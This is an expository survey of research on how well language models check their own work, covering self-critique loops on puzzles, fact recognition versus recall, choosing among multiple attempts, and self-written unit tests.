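One of the graphs has 14 points, numbered 0 to 13, and 17 lines: 0–7, 0–8, 0–9, 0–11, 1–13, 2–9, 3–8, 3–11, 3–12, 4–12, 5–11, 6–9, 7–10, 7–13, 9–11, 10–13 and 11–13. Three colours are enough. On its second attempt, GPT-4 proposed:

- colour 1 for points 0, 1, 5, 6 and 10
- colour 2 for points 2, 3, 4, 7 and 11
- colour 3 for points 8, 9, 12 and 13

To check this, one looks up the colours at the two ends of each line. Line 0–7 joins colour 1 to colour 2, so it passes. Line 3–11 joins two points of colour 2, so it fails. The other 15 lines pass. Changing point 3 to colour 1 repairs the colouring, because the neighbours of point 3 have colours 2 and 3.

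In its critique, GPT-4 missed this fault and reported three false ones, at 2–3, 7–11 and 9–13. The points in each pair do share a colour, but GPT-4 invented the lines between them. Its next attempt had two faults, and GPT-4 still hadn't produced a correct colouring after 15 rounds of its own feedback.

This was GPT-4's usual mistake. When Stechly and colleagues showed it 100 correct colourings, it cited at least one nonexistent line in 72 of them. Its critiques were poor even when its verdicts were right. Given 100 Blocksworld plans that each contained an impossible action, it rejected 70, but it correctly identified the first impossible action and the unmet precondition in only eight.

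### Verdicts with and without working

The original checking prompts asked for a verdict with little or no working. Stechly and colleagues also tried prompts that told GPT-4 to reason step by step before deciding. They tested its verdicts on 4,100 proposed solutions to the Game of 24 and 500 to each of the other puzzles. Some of these solutions were correct, some had one deliberate error, some were random, and some were GPT-4's own.

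| Puzzle and checking prompt | Correct solutions accepted (TPR) | Incorrect solutions accepted (FPR) | Puzzles solved by the self-critique loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, direct verdict | 79% | 10% | 3% |
| Game of 24, step by step | 96% | 0.2% | 32% |
| Graph colouring, direct verdict | 4% | 7% | 2% |
| Graph colouring, step by step | 40% | 11% | 0% |
| Blocksworld, direct verdict | 85% | 19% | 55% |
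| Blocksworld, step by step | 76% | 8% | 53% |
| Mystery Blocksworld, direct verdict | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Mystery Blocksworld, step by step | 27% | 3% | 5% |

When GPT-4 judged graph colourings directly, it accepted a smaller share of the correct ones than of the incorrect ones, so a colouring it approved was less likely to be correct than one it rejected. Its verdicts were 72% accurate, while rejecting every colouring would have been 76% accurate.

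When GPT-4 wrote out the arithmetic, it checked Game of 24 answers almost perfectly, and the loop that used its verdicts came within six points of the loop that used a sound program as the checker. Writing out the arithmetic took 17 times as many output tokens. On the other puzzles, showing the working made GPT-4's verdicts somewhat more accurate but hardly changed how many puzzles the loop solved.

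The two versions of Blocksworld are the clearest evidence that the amount of computation a check requires doesn't predict how well a model does it. Both versions have the same rules, and a program needs the same number of steps to check a plan in either. Yet when GPT-4 judged plans directly, it accepted 85% of the valid plans written in ordinary words and 3% of those written in misleading words.

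GPT-4 was also worst at judging its own mistakes. It rejected all 100 random Blocksworld plans but accepted 17 of 45 invalid plans it had written. In the Game of 24, it judged 96% of random expressions correctly but 71% of its own.

### How much the feedback contributes

Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of a loop with a sound checking program comes from having enough guesses. In their graph-colouring tests, fifteen fresh attempts solved 40% of the graphs, and no version with feedback did better, including one that listed every clashing line (34%). Fresh attempts also use fewer tokens, because the prompt doesn't grow with each failure. On the Game of 24, 150 fresh attempts solved 70%, compared with a reported 74% at about the same cost for Tree of Thoughts, a search method in which the model proposes and rates partial solutions.

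The Blocksworld results fit the conclusion less well. Feedback that named the first error raised the success rate from 60% to 87%, compared with 68% for 15 fresh attempts and 72% for 25. Accurate feedback can therefore help with plans, although listing every error was no better (83%).

The program was essential in every case. When Stechly and colleagues instead took the most common of 15 answers, scores were within two points of those from a single attempt. Agreement between answers is a poor sign of correctness on puzzles with many right answers. In graph colouring, swapping two colours throughout a correct solution produces another correct solution.

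### Self-critique that improves plans

In late 2025, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported much better results from self-critique in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*. They ran a similar loop with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, and accuracy on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks rose from 49.8% to 85.5%. When the model judged each plan five times and took a majority vote, accuracy reached 89.3%, close to the 91.5% from a loop with a sound validator.

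The main difference is in the checking prompt, which gives the rules of the puzzle and tells the model to look up the preconditions of every action in the plan, verify that they hold, and write down the resulting state. In one example, the ninth step of a plan was to pick up block 2. The model rejected the plan because its notes showed that block 3 had been on top of block 2 since the sixth step. It rejected two more plans for similar reasons and then accepted a correct one.

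Bohnet and colleagues removed parts of this prompt in turn and tested each version on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks.

| Checking prompt | First plan | After up to 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and three-part procedure | 55.7% | 79.5% |
| Procedure without the rules | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| Only told to verify each action | 55.2% | 64.0% |
| Only told to reason through the plan | 56.1% | 57.5% |

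A general request to reason therefore added almost nothing, while the explicit procedure added 24 points, probably because the model tended to accept a plan early under the weakest prompt, often wrongly. Each problem needs at least two calls to the model, one to plan and one to check, and the average was 3.4 calls under the weakest prompt and 6.1 under the fullest.

This explains much of the disagreement with the earlier study, but not all of it. When Bohnet and colleagues used the prompt templates from Stechly and colleagues with problems in ordinary English, self-critique added 0.7 points without step-by-step reasoning and 9.4 with it. The gains rose to 7 and 26 points when the same problems were written in a formal planning language, perhaps because its notation makes each precondition easy to look up. The gains also varied by model: GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each gained more than 21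 points on Blocksworld, while Gemma 2 27B, a smaller open model, gained nothing. GPT-4 had also improved on Blocksworld in the earlier study, so the two studies agree on the direction of the effect.

The prompt that produced the best results contained eight example checks whose verdicts agreed with a validator, so it included some outside evidence. These examples can't explain most of the gain, because the table's top row didn't use them.

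On Mystery Blocksworld, self-critique raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score from 22.3% to 35.2%, or 37.8% with voting. Using a sound validator in the same loop gave 37.3%. The model could now check these plans about as well as it needed to, so its score was limited by its ability to write them. Checking remained the weak point on harder Mini-Grid problems, in which a robot has to find keys and cross rooms. Self-critique added 3.8 points on these problems, compared with 12.6 for a validator.

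### Sudoku and the size of the model

Song and colleagues tested self-verification on 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles. A correct solution keeps the given numbers and has the digits 1 to 4 once in every row, column and two-by-two block, so checking an answer takes 12 short comparisons. The researchers sampled 128 answers per puzzle from Qwen-2 models, and each model reasoned about whether to accept its own answers.

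| Qwen-2 model | Accuracy | Gain from filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 0.7% | −0.1 points |
| 1.5 billion | 0.6% | 0.0 points |
| 7 billion | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| 72 billion | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

(Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) The 7B model failed on sudoku even though it wrote almost three correct answers per puzzle on average and had some ability to check answers on other tasks. On GSM8K, its yes-or-no verdicts gave it a relative gap of 16%, which means that they captured about a sixth of the possible improvement. Its relative gap on sudoku was zero.

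The 72B model's relative gap was about 20% on both sudoku and GSM8K. Its accuracy nearly tripled on sudoku and rose by only 2.5 points on GSM8K, but it started at 82% on GSM8K and had less room to improve there. So even the model that could check sudoku got no greater relative benefit from doing so than from checking school mathematics, although a sudoku solution takes very little computation to check.

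### Facts that a model recognises before it can recall them

Song and colleagues expected no gap on factual questions, because they thought answering and checking both depend on whether the model has learned the fact. They tested this on 3,610 trivia questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The four Qwen-2 models answered between 6.5% and 41.5% correctly, and filtering answers by the models' own verdicts changed accuracy by less than one point for each model.

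Davidson and colleagues suspected that the result depends on how often a fact appears in a model's training data. Outsiders can't count this for real facts, so the researchers invented 150, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on them. The training data contained only statements. After each pass through the sentences, the researchers asked the models to supply the missing answer and, separately, to judge proposed answers. They asked both whether each proposed answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so that a tendency to say "true" wouldn't raise a model's score.

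All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could produce them. For a time, verification was well above chance while recall was near zero. Recall then caught up in most of the models, although Phi-4 Mini, one of the smallest, still had a gap at the end. The models' training loss, which measures how well they predict the training sentences, fell steadily throughout and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

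The order makes sense if recognition needs only a weak association. A model can accept Hoibalbali as the cure if that pair is more familiar than a false one, but to recall the cure it must produce the whole unfamiliar name. However, some of the false statements were probably easy to reject. The control questions asked whether Hoibalbali cures a real disease such as malaria, and a model can reject that using what it already knows about malaria.

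In a second experiment, the researchers further trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences of real-world facts. Recall of the invented facts collapsed. Verification declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher level, especially in larger models and those trained longer on the invented facts. A model may therefore recognise an answer it once knew but can no longer produce.

In the third experiment, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one and continued training. When asked the question, the models switched to the new answer, but when asked to verify, they accepted both the new answer and the old one. The new sentences did not state that the old answer was wrong. This is a serious weakness in a checker because real-world reports often update facts in the same way, such as by naming a new office-holder without stating that the previous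 one has left.

Recent commercial models show a milder form of this. On questions about the Billboard Hot 100, the weekly US chart of popular songs, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were less likely to reject a song that had held the position in question in a neighbouring week than to reject a random song from the top ten. The effect was strongest one week away and faded by five weeks.

### Share indexes, basketball scores and lottery numbers

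Davidson and colleagues tested whether the pattern from the invented facts holds for real ones. They asked models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families about three kinds of record from 2002 to 2024. Daily closing values of the S&P 500, an index of US share prices, get wide coverage. Scores of games in the National Basketball Association (NBA) get less, and winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery get very little. For each record, the models had to supply the value, accept the true one and reject a false one. The false index values were within 2% of the true ones, the false scores were off by up to ten points, and the false lottery results differed in two of the five main numbers.

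Recent and well-covered events were the easiest to recall and to verify. As coverage fell, recall failed first, and verification also failed for the most obscure records. For lottery numbers, recall and verification were never both reliable, even for recent years.

The next table averages results across the three kinds of record, with the models at their low reasoning setting. The last column shows the calculated verification accuracy if a model correctly judged every fact it could recall and tossed a coin on the rest.

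| Model | Values recalled | True values accepted | False values accepted | Verification accuracy | Recall plus coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 36% | 73% | 72.5% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 71% | 46% | 63% | 65% |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 49% | 71% | 39% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 17% | 83% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 25% | 82% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 44% | 67% | 68% |

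Davidson and colleagues report the gap here as verification accuracy minus recall, without correcting for guesses. By this measure GPT 5.4 Nano has the widest gap, 39 points, although it recalled nothing and its verdicts were less accurate than coin tosses. For the other five models, the last two columns nearly match, so the averages are no evidence that these models recognise more than they recall.

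Particular periods give better evidence. On NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 recalled half of the scores, accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. Its verification accuracy was 84%, compared with the 75% it would get by relying on the scores it recalled and guessing at random on the rest. If two people disagreed about the score of one of these games and one of them was right, the model, judging each score separately, would accept only the right one 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time. Asking the model for the score would give the right answer only half the time.

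Models don't always rely on knowledge of an obscure fact when they judge whether a statement of it is correct. Several models declined to supply lottery numbers they didn't know, but none declined to judge whether the numbers they were shown were right. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that the numbers were probably right because statements in prompts of this kind are often copied from real records.

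A second model is also not a fully independent check. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false index value 3.3 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. The ratio was 2.3 for false basketball scores and 1.4 for false lottery numbers.

Moving from low to medium reasoning effort changed the share of values recalled by at most one percentage point. It also made the GPT models more likely to accept both true and false statements. GPT 5.4 Mini accepted 46% of false values at low effort and 57% at medium. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, based on 4 million responses from 13 models. They estimate that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 have stored 95–98% of the facts in their benchmark, that many errors are failures to retrieve a stored fact, and that thinking recovers a substantial fraction of these.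 The two results may be compatible, because comparing low with medium effort doesn't measure any benefit from the first few steps of reasoning, and a closing value on a given date has few related facts that could help a model retrieve it.

### Why trivia questions showed no gap

Davidson and colleagues attribute the earlier null result to exposure. Trivia questions tend to concern well-covered facts, and with enough coverage a model can recall a fact as well as it can recognize it, which closes the gap. This can't be the whole explanation, because models that knew the facts should have scored much higher, and even the largest Qwen-2 model answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. The models may have known some of the facts well and others not at all, with few in between.

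The two studies also measured different things. Davidson and colleagues gave the models answers to judge, including the right one. Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers, so recognition could help only if the right answer was among the samples. If GPT 5.4 judged its own basketball scores as well as it judged the altered ones, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87% on games from around 2013. But a score the model just produced from a mistaken memory is likely to look more familiar to it than one a researcher changed at random.

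## Letting a model choose among its own attempts

A model can write eight answers to a question and then pick one to submit. How much it gains from choosing depends on how well it generates answers and how well it judges them, and these abilities usually improve together. Better judgment should help it choose, but as its generation improves, it makes fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones are harder to notice. Studies disagree about whether stronger models gain more from choosing, partly because they measure the gain differently.

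### Larger base models capture more of the possible gain

Song and colleagues tested base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training to follow instructions. They sampled 128 answers to each question in GSM8K and MATH, had each model judge its own answers, and measured how much accuracy rose among the answers that scored well. They tried several ways of judging:

- In multiple choice, the model labels an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and its probability for "Correct" is the score.
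- In chain-of-thought scoring, it writes out its reasons and then gives a verdict or a mark from 1 to 10.
- In a tournament, it compares answers two at a time, and the winners go through to the next round.

When models marked their answers from 1 to 10, the relative gap (the gain as a share of the room for improvement) grew steadily with training computation. Song and colleagues suggest that it grows linearly with the logarithm of that computation, so each tenfold increase would add about the same amount, although the amount differs between model families. The gap in percentage points showed no such trend. The smallest models, such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, gained nothing under nearly every method of judging, even though they answered some questions correctly.

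The researchers then separated the two roles by having Llama-2 and Qwen-2 models of different sizes judge one another's answers. With the other model held fixed, a larger verifier increased the gap, while a larger generator reduced it because its errors were harder to detect. Both effects apply when a model judges itself, which may be why the gain in percentage points follows no clear trend as models grow. When a small model judged a large one, there was sometimes no gain.

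### Why reasoning models gain little from judging themselves

Lu and colleagues got a less encouraging result from newer models. They tested 37 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on nine sets of questions covering mathematics, logic puzzles, sudoku, matrix multiplication, common sense and specialist knowledge. Each verifier was given a problem and one answer, reasoned about them, and labelled the answer correct or incorrect. The answers came from the verifier itself, other models in its family, or models in other families.

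Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from judging answers from models in other families. More accurate models did not gain more from self-verification. They accepted a larger share of wrong answers than less accurate models did when the answers were their own or came from a model in the same family, and a slightly smaller share when the answers came from other families.

Reasoning training made this pattern stronger. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after this training. Average accuracy rose by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. After training, both families rejected fewer of their own correct answers but accepted more of their own wrong ones, and the gain from self-verification fell. Both, especially Qwen3, also became more useful for judging other families' answers.

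One explanation is that verifiers are lenient towards reasoning that resembles their own. To test this, the researchers converted solutions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured the similarity between two models' solutions to the same problems. Across 108 pairings of models from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers and produced smaller gains when the solver's solutions resembled their own.

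The other explanation is that reasoning models have already checked their work. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", which suggest that a model is checking itself without being asked. These phrases appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Counting them doesn't show that the checks worked, since a model can write "wait" and then repeat its mistake. But the model families that used these phrases most also gained almost nothing from a separate round of checking.

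Unprompted checking could also explain why these models accept more of their own wrong answers, even if they don't prefer a familiar style. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and would detect 28 of those mistakes on inspection. It would accept the other 12, so its false positive rate is 30%. If training then teaches it to check its work as it goes, and it repairs 24 of the 28 before answering, 16 wrong answers remain. It still can't detect 12 of these, so its false positive rate rises to 75%. The rate rises even though the model's judgement is no worse, because it has already fixed most of the mistakes it can recognise.

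The advantage of judging another family is harder to interpret. When a strong model judges other families, many of the answers come from weaker solvers. These leave more room for improvement, and Song and colleagues found that their errors are easier to detect, so some of the benefit attributed to a different family may come from the solver being weaker. Model strength may also affect the similarity measure, because two strong models will both write many correct solutions, and correct solutions to the same problem tend to look alike.

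A verifier can also be too different from the generator. *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* (2025) reports that outside reward models, which are trained to score answers, barely improved on a majority vote when the generator had been trained further. The paper attributes this to such generators writing in a narrow style, unlike the answers the reward models were trained on.

### Reconciling the two studies

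Lu and colleagues point out that Song and colleagues tested older models, and that the older families in their own study, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, also gained something from self-verification. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from measuring the gain in different units. A relative gap of 20% means a gain of ten points for a model that starts at 50% accuracy but only two for one that starts at 90%, so the gain in points can shrink as models improve even if they stay as good at catching their own mistakes. The difference in units doesn't explain the fall in Qwen3's gain if its relative gap fell too, and Lu and colleagues don't use that measure.

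Their measure, verifier gain, also pools the answers to all questions, so a verifier can score well just by accepting more answers to the easy ones. To check the measure, they ran rejection sampling with 144 pairings of solver and verifier, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. Verifier gain was a good predictor of which pairings would improve most. But a strong correlation doesn't show how large the improvement is, and the pooling could make even the small gains from self-verification look larger than they are.

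### Hard problems and convincing mistakes

*Variation in Verification* (2025) examines how problem difficulty and generator strength affect a verifier's two error rates. Verifiers recognised correct answers more often on easier problems, but their ability to reject wrong answers did not vary predictably with difficulty. It depended mainly on the generator, and stronger generators made errors that were harder to identify. Models that were better at solving problems were generally also better verifiers, but this relationship was linear only on problems of medium difficulty.

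When a model chooses among its own attempts at an easy problem, most of them are right and a random choice does well. The choice matters more when most attempts are wrong, but verifiers are worst at recognising right answers on those problems. If one attempt in eight is right and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, an accepted answer is 56% likely to be right. If the verifier accepts only half of the right answers, and still 10% of wrong ones, this falls to 42%.

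Training a model to answer better may not fix this. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked both abilities during training and found that better generation did not bring a matching improvement in self-verification, even on the same task.

### Eight attempts at competition problems

In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested how often current models choose a correct answer when at least one of their attempts is correct. Each model wrote eight solutions to each of 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and picked one using its own judgement. Every AIME answer is a whole number, so grading is exact.

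GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer on 47 of the problems (54.7%) and chose a right answer on 36 (41.9%), so on 11 problems it had a right answer available and submitted a wrong one. Jain calculates that it recovered 36% of its headroom, the difference between its accuracy on a single attempt and its success rate with perfect selection. That implies a single-attempt accuracy of about 35%, so the model's choices added about seven percentage points, and perfect selection would have added another 13.

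The other model, Gemini-3.5-flash, recovered 43% of its headroom. Jain also reports that the stronger generator fell short by more points, and concludes that the problem grows with capability. Two models from different families are weak evidence for a trend. A stronger generator can also fall short by more points while recovering a larger share of its headroom, if its samples contain enough additional right answers.

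Jain also tried outside judges. A stronger judge from another family raised the score by 3.5 points compared with self-selection, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. With 86 problems, those are differences of three problems and two problems, so they weakly support Jain's conclusion that an outside verifier helps only when it is at least as capable as the generator. Majority voting didn't solve the problem either, because the answers varied too much.

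### From marks to a ranking

In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) use a more elaborate method of choosing. They developed it mainly on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks, such as speeding up a database query, that an AI agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Each attempt is a long record of the agent's commands and the computer's responses.

The usual way to get a score from a model is to ask for one and take the number it writes. But the model assigns a probability to every possible score before it writes one, and this method discards most of that information. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 5, a model gives one attempt a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and gives another a 55% chance of a 5, a 30% chance of a 4 and a 15% chance of a 3. The most likely score is 5 for both, so the attempts tie. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their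 probabilities, gives 4.6 for the first attempt and 4.4 for the second, which puts the first ahead.

Kwok and colleagues compute this expected mark on a 20-point scale. They then average it over several readings of the same attempt and over several criteria:

score = average over criteria and readings of Σ (probability of each mark × value of that mark).

Repeated readings reduce random error but can't correct a misjudgement the model makes every time. The separate criteria are whether the attempt meets all the task's requirements, whether its final output has the expected form, and whether the logs are free of signs of failure.

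To measure the effect of each part, the researchers showed Gemini 2.5 Flash pairs of attempts at the same task, one successful and one failed, and counted how often the successful one got the higher score. Using the probabilities of 20 marks instead of only the most likely one raised this figure from 73.1% to 77.5%. Going from one reading to 16 raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%. Each criterion alone gave 75.2% to 76.4%, and all three together gave 78.3%. Song and colleagues had found a similar benefit from combining checks. For Qwen-2 72B, three ways of judging gave gains of 2.1 to 2.5 points each, and keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gain of 3.7 points.

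The finer scores seem to help mostly by breaking ties. With ordinary marks and a single reading, 27% of the pairs tied. The average difference in score between successful and failed attempts, divided by its spread, rose only from 0.775 to 0.799 with the finer scale. In one pair that the researchers judged 100 times, ordinary marks from 1 to 5 favoured the successful attempt 12 times and tied 88 times, so settling ties by coin toss would give the right choice 56% of the time. Using expected marks on the same scale raised this to 69%, and using the 20-point scale raised it to 77%.

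### Comparing attempts in pairs

In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two attempts in the same prompt and picks the better one. *V1* (2026) argues that this is more reliable than scoring each answer separately. A likely reason is that models overrate their own work. In Song and colleagues' tests, every model gave its own answers 10 out of 10 more often than any other score. If a model overrates both answers equally, the error cancels out when it compares them. The drawback is that the judge picks a winner even when both answers are wrong.

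Comparing every pair of attempts takes a lot of compute, since 20 attempts make 190 pairs. V1 instead runs a tournament that focuses most of its comparisons on pairs where it is hard to tell which attempt is better. V1 also trains one model to both write and compare answers, and reports that this works better than training it only to write answers or training it to score them one at a time.

Kwok and colleagues' tournament works as follows:

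1. It arranges the attempts in a random circle and compares each with its two neighbours. Every attempt appears once in first position and once in second, which offsets any tendency of the judge to favour a position.
2. It selects the few attempts that did best in this round as pivots.
3. It compares every other attempt with each pivot, and the pivots with one another.
4. It submits the attempt with the highest average result over all its comparisons.

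Each comparison produces a probability rather than a win or loss. If the two scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are R₁ and R₂, the first attempt receives 1/(1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)) and the second receives the rest. With scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the first gets 0.57 and the second 0.43, so an attempt that loses narrowly still receives almost as much as the winner. In a knockout tournament, one narrow loss eliminates an attempt. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) reports that some right answers lost because they met another strong candidate in an early round.

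With 20 attempts per task, a single attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time. Choosing among them with V1's tournament raised this to 64.6%, using 1,400 comparisons over the whole benchmark. The pivot tournament reached 67.1% with 9,630 comparisons, and comparing all pairs reached 67.4% with 13,111. V1's tournament therefore achieved about four fifths of the gain from comparing all pairs, with about a tenth of the comparisons.

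Kwok and colleagues also compared the methods on SWE-bench Lite, a set of bugs from real software projects, and on problems from two mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT.

| Method | SWE-bench Lite | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 23.5% | 71.5% | 52.0% |
| Scoring answers one at a time | 29.7% | 83.3% | 63.5% |
| V1 | 31.0% | 86.0% | 73.3% |
| LLM-as-a-Verifier | 33.0% | 90.0% | 73.3% |

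Scoring answers one at a time gave more than half of the best gain on each test. Comparing them helped most on HMMT, where it added almost ten more points. The difference between the last two methods on AIME is small, given that the competition has only 30 problems a year.

### When the judge is a different model

Most of the headline results for LLM-as-a-Verifier come from one model judging another's attempts, so they don't measure self-verification. In the main Terminal-Bench run, GPT-5.5 made five attempts at each task and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among them. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among three attempts, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The table compares these runs with Jain's. The last column gives the gain from choosing as a share of the gain from perfect selection.

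| Test and generator | Judge | One attempt | Chosen attempt | Perfect selection | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, GPT-5.4-mini (Jain) | Same model | about 35% | 41.9% | 54.7% | 36% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.5 (Kwok and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified, three models (Kwok and colleagues) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |

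By this measure, the Terminal-Bench result, a record when Kwok and colleagues published it, is about as good as the AIME result that Jain presents as a failure. Choosing among attempts gained three tasks out of 89 and missed another five. On SWE-bench Verified, the chosen attempts scored only 1.4 points higher than Claude Opus 4.5 alone.

These runs do count against the idea that an outside judge must be at least as capable as the generator. Gemini 2.5 Flash is older and weaker than GPT-5.5, and its choices still helped. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) described a similar case when they first announced the method. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among five attempts by Claude Opus 4.6, which raised Opus's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 81.8% to 86.4%.

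Less evidence comes from runs in which the same model was both generator and judge. On TauBench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash proposed several possible actions at each step and a judge picked one. Success rose from 48.7% with one proposal per step to 55.7% with nine. The judge was probably Gemini 2.5 Flash too, since Kwok and colleagues used it for most of their other tests.

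A clearer case is DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model, which judged its own five attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1. Its reported success rate rose from 79% for a single attempt to 88% after selection. However, a model's score on this benchmark varies with its version and with the software that runs it. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* gives a score of 82.7% for the version dated 31 July, and from that baseline the improvement would be about five points instead of nine.

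### What the judge can see

DeepSeek V4 Flash may have had an advantage over GPT-5.4-mini because the attempts it was choosing among, though its own, contained evidence that didn't come from a language model. A Terminal-Bench record includes what happened when the agent ran its commands, such as error messages, test results and file contents, whereas a solution to an AIME problem consists only of the model's own reasoning.

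The pair of attempts that the researchers judged 100 times shows how this can help. The task was to rewrite a slow database query to run faster and return the same output. In the successful attempt, the agent let the original query run for the full five minutes and compared its output directly with the new query's. In the failed attempt, the agent twice stopped the original query before it finished, then ran it on a copy of the database with indexes added to speed up searches. This comparison was unsound because the query returned only the first 500 rows, and rows that tied in the sort order could be ordered differently on the indexed copy.

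To prefer the successful attempt, Gemini 2.5 Flash only had to identify that one agent had compared the outputs on the original database and the other hadn't. It didn't have to work out whether two complicated queries were equivalent. It consistently identified this flaw in its written reasoning, though often in mild terms, but a single score from 1 to 5 usually didn't reflect it.

Command output can't be the whole explanation, because selection also worked on mathematics. In Kwok and colleagues' tests, it raised accuracy by 18.5 points on AIME, where the attempts were written solutions. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* reports that its method chose a wrong answer when a right one was available on 1.3% of AIME problems with attempts by GPT-5.2, and on none with attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro. On HMMT, GPT-5.2's attempts included no right answer on 57% of the problems,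 and the method missed an available right answer on 1.1%. These low figures don't necessarily mean that the judge was good, because it can't make a mistake on a problem where the model's attempts are all right or all wrong.

The method of choosing probably explains some of the difference between the AIME results, since comparisons and repeated readings did better than single scores. The generators also differed in accuracy. GPT-5.4-mini got about 35%, which is low for a 2026 model on AIME and half of what Kwok and colleagues' generator achieved. Either Jain's problems were unusually hard or the model had little room to reason. If it also had little room when judging, it would have chosen less well, much as GPT-4 judged puzzle solutions worse when it gave a verdict without showing its working.

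Right answers were also scarcer for GPT-5.4-mini. On the 47 problems where it had at least one right answer, a random choice would have been right about 63% of the time, and the model's own choice was right 77% of the time. GPT-5.5 usually chose a successful attempt on Terminal-Bench because most of its attempts were successful. The corresponding figures there are 90% for a random choice and 94% for the model's own.

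A more direct test of the role of command output would be to delete it from the records and have the same model choose again, but the closest available evidence is a comparison of judges. Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 give ordinary marks from 1 to 10 to pairs of Terminal-Bench attempts. Averaged over 16 readings, its marks were higher for the successful attempt in 79.1% of pairs, compared with 77.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with expected marks. When GPT-5.5 wrote the reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Flash turned it into expected marks, the figure was 81.2%. GPT-5.5 is a much stronger generator but was only slightly better at judging, as one would expect if much of the useful evidence was already in the record for either model to read.

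## Tests that a model writes for its own code

A unit test runs a function on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Running the function provides evidence from outside the model, much as command output did in the Terminal-Bench records. But when a model writes the test, the expected result is only the model's prediction of what the function should return.

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns True for leap years. Every fourth year is a leap year, except that century years must be divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 wasn't. A model might write either of these programs (the % sign gives the remainder after division):

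```python
def is_leap(year):   # wrong
    return year % 4 == 0

def is_leap(year):   # right
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

It might also write a right test, which expects False for 1900, or a wrong one, which expects True. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Right test (1900 gives False) | Wrong test (1900 gives True) |
|---|---|---|
| Right program | Passes, and the model keeps it | Fails, and the model may "fix" a program that works |
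| Wrong program | Fails, which exposes the bug | Passes, and the bug remains |

*Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) identifies two weaknesses in self-written tests: wrong expected results, and inputs that don't expose the fault. For example, a model that treats every fourth year as a leap year will tend to write a faulty program and a test with the same error, so the program passes. Even a correct test can miss the fault if it only checks that 2024 returns True, since both the faulty program and a correct one would pass.

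Writing a test can be easier than writing the program. As Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, a test needs the answer for only one input, not a method that works for every input. The model can choose an input it finds easy, but faulty programs often handle easy inputs correctly too.

### Agreement between programs and tests

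Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, used self-written tests to choose among programs by Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes 100 programs for the task.
2. In a separate prompt, which contains the task but none of the programs, it writes up to 500 tests.
3. The system runs every program on every test.
4. It groups together the programs that pass exactly the same tests.
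5. It multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass, and submits a program from the group with the highest score.

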